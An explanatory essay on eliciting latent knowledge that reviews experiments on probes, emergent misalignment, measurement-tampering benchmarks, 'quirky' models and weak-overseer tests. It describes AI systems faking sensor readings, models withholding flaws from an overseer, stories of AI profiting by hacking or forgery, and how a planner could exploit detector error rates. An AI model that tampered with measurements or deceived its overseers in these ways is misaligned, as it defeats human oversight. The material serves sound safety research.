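In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. He then measured how each model split probability between the correct solution and all the errors his program could generate. A model that copied the training frequencies would give the correct solution 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%, and smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors consistently followed one false rule, the correct solution got 43.5% to 48.8%,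 depending on the model's size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter.

A human simulator's mistakes resemble the consistent errors more than the random ones, because they all follow from one model of what people notice. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Krestnikov's models were trained on conflicting answers, while a reporter is trained on answers on which both rules agree. The models did favour the truth over another false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a solution, by 55.6% to 44.4% in the 86-million-parameter model. Krestnikov also ran two experiments to show that models favour whatever compresses the data best, but both turned out to measure something else.

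Work on emergent misalignment is closer to the reporter's situation. Researchers fine-tune a language model on a narrow task, and it then misbehaves on many unrelated ones. The training data seem equally compatible with narrow and broad misbehaviour, yet models often learn the broad kind. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted one narrow task equally well without the broad misbehaviour, but found no strong examples. They could predict fine-grained differences in the model's later behaviour from its internal activations before fine-tuning. If reporters are similar, what the predictor already contains, including its model of people, may matter more than small changes to the training procedure.

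Even these preferences may be fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely an effect of response length in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still treats why narrow fine-tuning generalises so broadly as an open question. A developer whose penalty seemed to produce an honest reporter would therefore have to check that the result didn't depend on something as trivial as the length of the training answers.

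## What have experiments on language models shown?

The SmartVault is hypothetical, but researchers have tested smaller versions of its problem on language models. In most of these experiments, the reporter is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. In each test, the reporter could track something other than the truth, such as the model's own output or a tampered measurement. These alternatives are mostly easier to tell from the truth than a competent person's conclusion would be.

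### One clause and no answers

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find truth inside language models by description alone, without any training answers. The main clause of their description is that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. This linking clause mentions neither appearances nor observers.

Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" It completes each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and records the model's activations for both versions. It then subtracts the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. Finally, it trains the probe to give each text a probability of being true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes"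 text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, training minimises the average of this loss:

- (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, which the second term discourages.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment that made both answers equally common. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions and wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe was not just predicting the model's answer.

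A probe that swaps true and false in every answer satisfies the clause about "not" just as well as one that doesn't, because it still gives a statement and its negation opposite values. Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to decide whether each probe's labels needed swapping. They point out that a clause about "and" could in principle settle this without the correct answers. "A and B" is true in only one of the four combinations of truth values for A and B, while a probe with swapped labels would label it true in the other three. But the opinions of anyone who reasons consistently also obey the rules for "not" and "and", so neither clause separates the truth from what such a person believes.

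### Banana, Shed and Alice

A year later, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the negation clause rules out very little. Let h be any rule that gives each question the value 0 or 1. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero. If h is 1, then p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0, so the first term is (1 − 1)² and the second is 0². The rule could be "the correct answer is yes", "a human would answer yes" or "the question has an even number of letters". Their second theorem covers probes whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. For any such probe and any rule, another probe follows the rule and has the same loss, provided we correct a small bias in the original formula.

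The theorems don't predict which rule training will find, and a simple probe may be unable to express most of them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In one, which tested whether probes could identify positive film reviews, they added "Banana" to the end of half the texts and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy about the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance. Two standard methods for finding the main groupings in data sorted the texts by the added word instead. Contrast-consistent search also did so perfectly in many but not all of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values.

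The next experiment is closer to the human simulator. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review. The researchers chose her opinions at random, so her opinion matched the review's actual sentiment about half the time. The methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but did badly at predicting the sentiment of the reviews.

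So a language model can contain a variable for an observer's verdict, and that variable can be easier to find than the truth. The activations in this experiment also encoded the truth. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted them, the texts fell into two large groups according to Alice's opinion, and each group had subgroups according to the review itself. Both divisions satisfy the negation clause, and the search found the more prominent one.

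However, the prompt stated Alice's opinion, whereas a human simulator has to work out what somebody would conclude. In a further experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general position, and the model had to infer what she would say about the topic of each text. Almost half of the probes still learned her opinion for texts about companies, but for the other topics the probes mostly gave the correct answers.

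The clause may have contributed little even when the original method worked. Farquhar and colleagues found that the method makes much the same predictions as a standard statistical method with no term for negation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes part of the problem to the subtraction step, which removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, their last word. The next most prominent difference need not be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated searches to have the same trouble telling a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

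### A vault made of code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases where the evidence is false. It introduces four datasets, each with a *trusted* part, where every measurement agrees with the truth, and an *untrusted* part, where some measurements have been tampered with. The trusted part corresponds to the cases that people understand. The techniques being tested are not given the true answers for the untrusted part.

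The first dataset turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that starts with a Diamond object in it. A "protector" and a "robber" run pieces of code that may add objects, remove them or alter the vault. The diamond is safe if the list still contains a Diamond object at the end. Three measurements are supposed to show whether it does: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

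In one example, the protector puts a rock as hard as a diamond in the vault and rewrites the vault's functions so that they always report a diamond's shine and print "Diamond". The robber then takes the diamond, and all three measurements still come out positive. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. They use the term real positive for a case in which the measurements are positive and the diamond is there.

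The training data have 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. All the measurements are positive in 10,000 of the untrusted programs, of which 8,000 are real positives and 2,000 are fake. The measurements are all negative in another 7,000 and disagree in the remaining 3,000. A reporter that relied only on the measurements would therefore be wrong about a fifth of the untrusted programs whose measurements are all positive.

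To score a detector, the researchers pick one real and one fake positive at random and see which it rates higher. The score is the probability that it rates the real one higher, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The results varied a good deal between the datasets:

| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still in the list? | Shine, hardness and printed description | Three techniques scored 0.93, 0.91 and 0.89 |
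| Generated stories | Will the AI in the story really make its target profit? | What an auditor would find from three enquiries | The best technique beat the simple baselines but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Whether a rewritten text has features that the condition would have added | The best technique beat the simple baselines but not a probe trained on true answers |
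| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Whether it passes its tests | No technique beat the simple baselines |

Roger and colleagues describe the diamond result inconsistently. In one passage they write that no technique comes close to a probe trained on the true answers, but elsewhere they write that several nearly match it. The scores are high, but a detector at 0.93 still rates the fake higher in about 7 pairs out of 100.

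A planner could exploit the detectors' errors. The researchers chose cut-offs intended to let through 5% of the fakes, and the two best detectors let through 3.8% and 3.5%. If each fake had an independent 3.8% chance of passing, a planner that tried 100 would have about a 98% chance of getting at least one through. The experiment doesn't test this, because it used a fixed set of programs and didn't search for ones that would fool the detectors.

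More worryingly, probes trained only on trusted stories, where every answer was right, did worse than guessing on the untrusted ones, which were the cases that mattered. They scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate fake successes above real ones. This may be partly because the AI in some untrusted stories really does earn its money, but by hacking or forgery.

### Why failed tampering is useful

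The highest score on the diamond dataset came from a technique that uses the 3,000 cases with conflicting measurements. Suppose two cameras watch a diamond and a thief hacks only one of them. The pictures disagree, so people can tell that something is wrong without knowing what happened. When a plan without tampering fails to protect the diamond, both cameras usually show an empty pedestal, so conflicting measurements can be evidence of failed tampering.

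Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish cases with conflicting measurements from trusted cases. They then applied it to cases in which all the measurements were positive, hoping that successful tampering would look like failed tampering inside the model. This comes close to fixing what the word "tampered" refers to, because developers can find examples of tampering from the measurements alone, without asking a reporter. The method needs a word such as "tampered" because the measurements can't identify the cases in which the diamond is gone but everything looks fine.

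The second difference is why the measurements agree. A diamond in the vault explains all three positive results, but if it is missing, something else has to make them agree, such as a hard rock and two rewritten functions. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to use the reasons for consistency to tell such cases apart. One of the techniques, exclusion fine-tuning, tries to do this by training the model to predict the combined result on data that leaves out the untrusted cases in which every measurement is positive. The aim is to make the prediction depend on the diamond and not on signs of tampering. Exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89, but a simpler version without the training on individual measurements scored 0.90, and Roger and colleagues doubt that their explanation accounts for the result.

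The text and function datasets lack the first kind of evidence. Without any tampering, an incorrect program can pass some tests and fail others because of an ordinary mistake. For example, a program that should add two numbers but doubles the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 but fails 1 + 2 = 3. Roger and colleagues aren't sure whether the results on these datasets are weak because the techniques are flawed or only because the data is unrealistic. They also warn that some real tampering may leave no evidence even when it fails.

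A high diamond score doesn't establish that a probe has learned to detect whether the diamond is there. When Roger and colleagues tested the detectors, they left out cases in which the diamond was there but at least one measurement would have been positive without it, meaning that somebody had tampered with a sensor but the diamond was safe anyway. Without these cases, a detector of tampering can score as well as a detector of missing diamonds. The researchers left them out on purpose, because either detector would remove the incentive to tamper.

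It also does not rule out a careful human simulator. Although the measurements in the vault are misleading, a competent programmer could work out where the diamond went by reading the code line by line. The dataset therefore separates the truth from what someone would conclude from the measurements alone, but a reporter that simulated a patient programmer would still pass.

The detectors may not need to understand the code either. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, the scores stayed much the same. They take this as a hint that the models mostly use patterns unrelated to what they had learned about Python.

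### What Bob gets wrong

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, gave their models the true answers as well as false ones. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, which produced 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt, and makes systematic errors when the name is "Bob". (This Alice is reliable, unlike the one with random opinions about films.)

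Bob's errors follow fixed rules, and many are mistakes a person might make. He thinks that the most populous city in a region is its capital, and that any review with positive words is favourable. His arithmetic rule is stranger, because he accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the model's answers are correct. They point out that a probe could learn either "the correct answer" or "what the model will output" from these prompts. An experiment can settle this version of the argument from coincidence, because the two rules give different answers on prompts with Bob.

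They measured the outcome by the share of a gap that a probe recovers. The bottom of the gap is the score of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers, and the top is that of a probe trained on the truth with Alice's prompts:

- Share recovered = (probe's score − bottom) / (top − bottom)

The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap when it was trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The best type of probe scored 0.79 on average, between a lower reference score of 0.53 and an upper one of 0.87, recovering 75% of the gap.

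These results are more encouraging for direct translation than those of the experiments with film reviews. Nothing in the training answers favoured the truth over the model's output, yet the probes mostly tracked the truth. Probes on the network's middle layers usually gave the correct answer whoever was in the prompt, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on the type of question used in training. Developers can apply this rule without knowing the answers to the hard questions.

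Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it learned from all the questions. The drop matters because the method needs hardly any correct answers, so its advantage should be that it can also learn from questions nobody can answer.

They also built an alarm that compares a probe's readings across all layers with the readings for Alice's easy questions. Without any examples of Bob's answers, it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of about 0.95 at best. It may partly have reacted to the name "Bob", but it did worse on the datasets where the models hardly behaved differently for him, which suggests it detected more than the name. Like a tampering detector, the alarm flags a suspect answer but doesn't supply a better one.

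The test checks whether a probe reports the truth or the output of a model that imitates a mistaken person. It can't distinguish a probe that reports the truth from one that reports what Alice would say, because Alice is always right. The same is true of a probe that simulates any other well-informed person. The questions are hard for the models or for somebody without reference books, but people had already worked out the answers.

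### Experiments from 2026

Some contestants for the Alignment Research Center's prize had suggested labelling each training answer with the judge who gave it, then asking for a better judge's verdict. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* put a similar idea into practice by attaching a description of the evaluator to each training prompt and, after training, describing a better evaluator than any the model had encountered.

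In one experiment, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model had to say whether it was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned the model 1 point. Accepting one earned s points, where s was the evaluator's suggestibility, between 0.5 and 1.5. When s was above 1, the model earned more by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting it. After training, the label described an evaluator with a suggestibility of zero.

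Without labels, the models accepted wrong answers 47.9% of the time. With labels in random order, they did so 47.6% of the time, so the extra text alone made almost no difference. With correct labels, the rate fell to 21.6%, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These figures are averages, and individual runs differed. Of nine training runs that differed only in their random seed, six learned to use the label and three kept agreeing with the user. Results from contrast-consistent search also varied, with only some runs sorting the "Banana" and "Shed" texts perfectly by the added word.

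In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted texts and then asked it for an unbiased response. The labels raised its score on a measure of even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, though it had scored 82.0% before this training. The grader was a language model closely related to the one that wrote the training texts, so the researchers treat this result as an indication only.

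Both experiments required the model to extrapolate only a short way. Going from a suggestibility of 0.5 to zero is a small step compared with going from human judges to one who could detect any tampering. A suggestible evaluator's approval does differ from the truth, but the truth in this case was the answer to a one-digit sum, which any competent person can check.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent test, in which the overseer really does lack the answers. The overseer is a smaller, weaker language model that stands in for a human. The researchers built test models that report the flaws in computer code that this overseer would find, and withhold those it would miss. In the test set, the overseer found about 8% of the hard flaws, while the stronger model that the researchers made their test models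 from found about 71%. On the hard cases, the overseer's conclusion therefore usually differs from the truth, as it does when tampering is undetectable.

However, the test models do not need to represent what the overseer would conclude about each program. Finke and colleagues call a flaw easy or hard according to its class, so writing outside the permitted memory counts as easy, for example, and failing to release memory counts as hard. A model can behave correctly by learning only which classes to report, and the researchers acknowledge that a more realistic test would define difficulty case by case. Human experts can also recognise these flaws, since the researchers took them from existing collections that record the type of flaw in each program.

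### When somebody has to mark the answers

Experimenters can score a reporter only on test cases where they know the right answer, even if they hide that answer from the reporter and from the people or models that train it. In every such case, a sufficiently well-informed human would therefore reach the right answer, however difficult the question.

Mallen and colleagues relate their work to a partial remedy known as *sandwiching*. Researchers choose questions that experts can answer, but let only less expert people help the model, and the experts then judge how well this worked. This can expose a reporter that simulates the less expert people, but not one that simulates the experts. The vault's owner also has to worry about tampering that would fool the experts.

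Failures in these experiments are more informative than successes. When the negation clause identified Alice's opinion instead of the truth, the truth was available in the same activations and easy to state, so an unusual predictor can't explain the failure. A success on questions with known answers may depend on conditions that the real problem lacks.

One such condition is a shared vocabulary. In the code vault, the diamond is an object named Diamond, and the truth about it is a fact about a Python list. The other tests use questions about topics such as capitals, sums and the mood of a review. Language models learn from human writing, which uses these concepts all the time, so their activations may well contain a simple direction for each one. None of these experiments involves a predictor that represents the room as constantly changing fields and has no variable for the diamond.

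Human writing also makes the human simulator easy to learn. Roger and colleagues think an ordinary chat model could solve some of their datasets if someone just asked it for the truth. They avoided this method because they expect it to fail once a model understands more than people do. Such a model would probably answer a question like "Is there a diamond?" the way humans would, because the texts it learned from contain many examples of what people think about such questions, but no answers that required more than human understanding.
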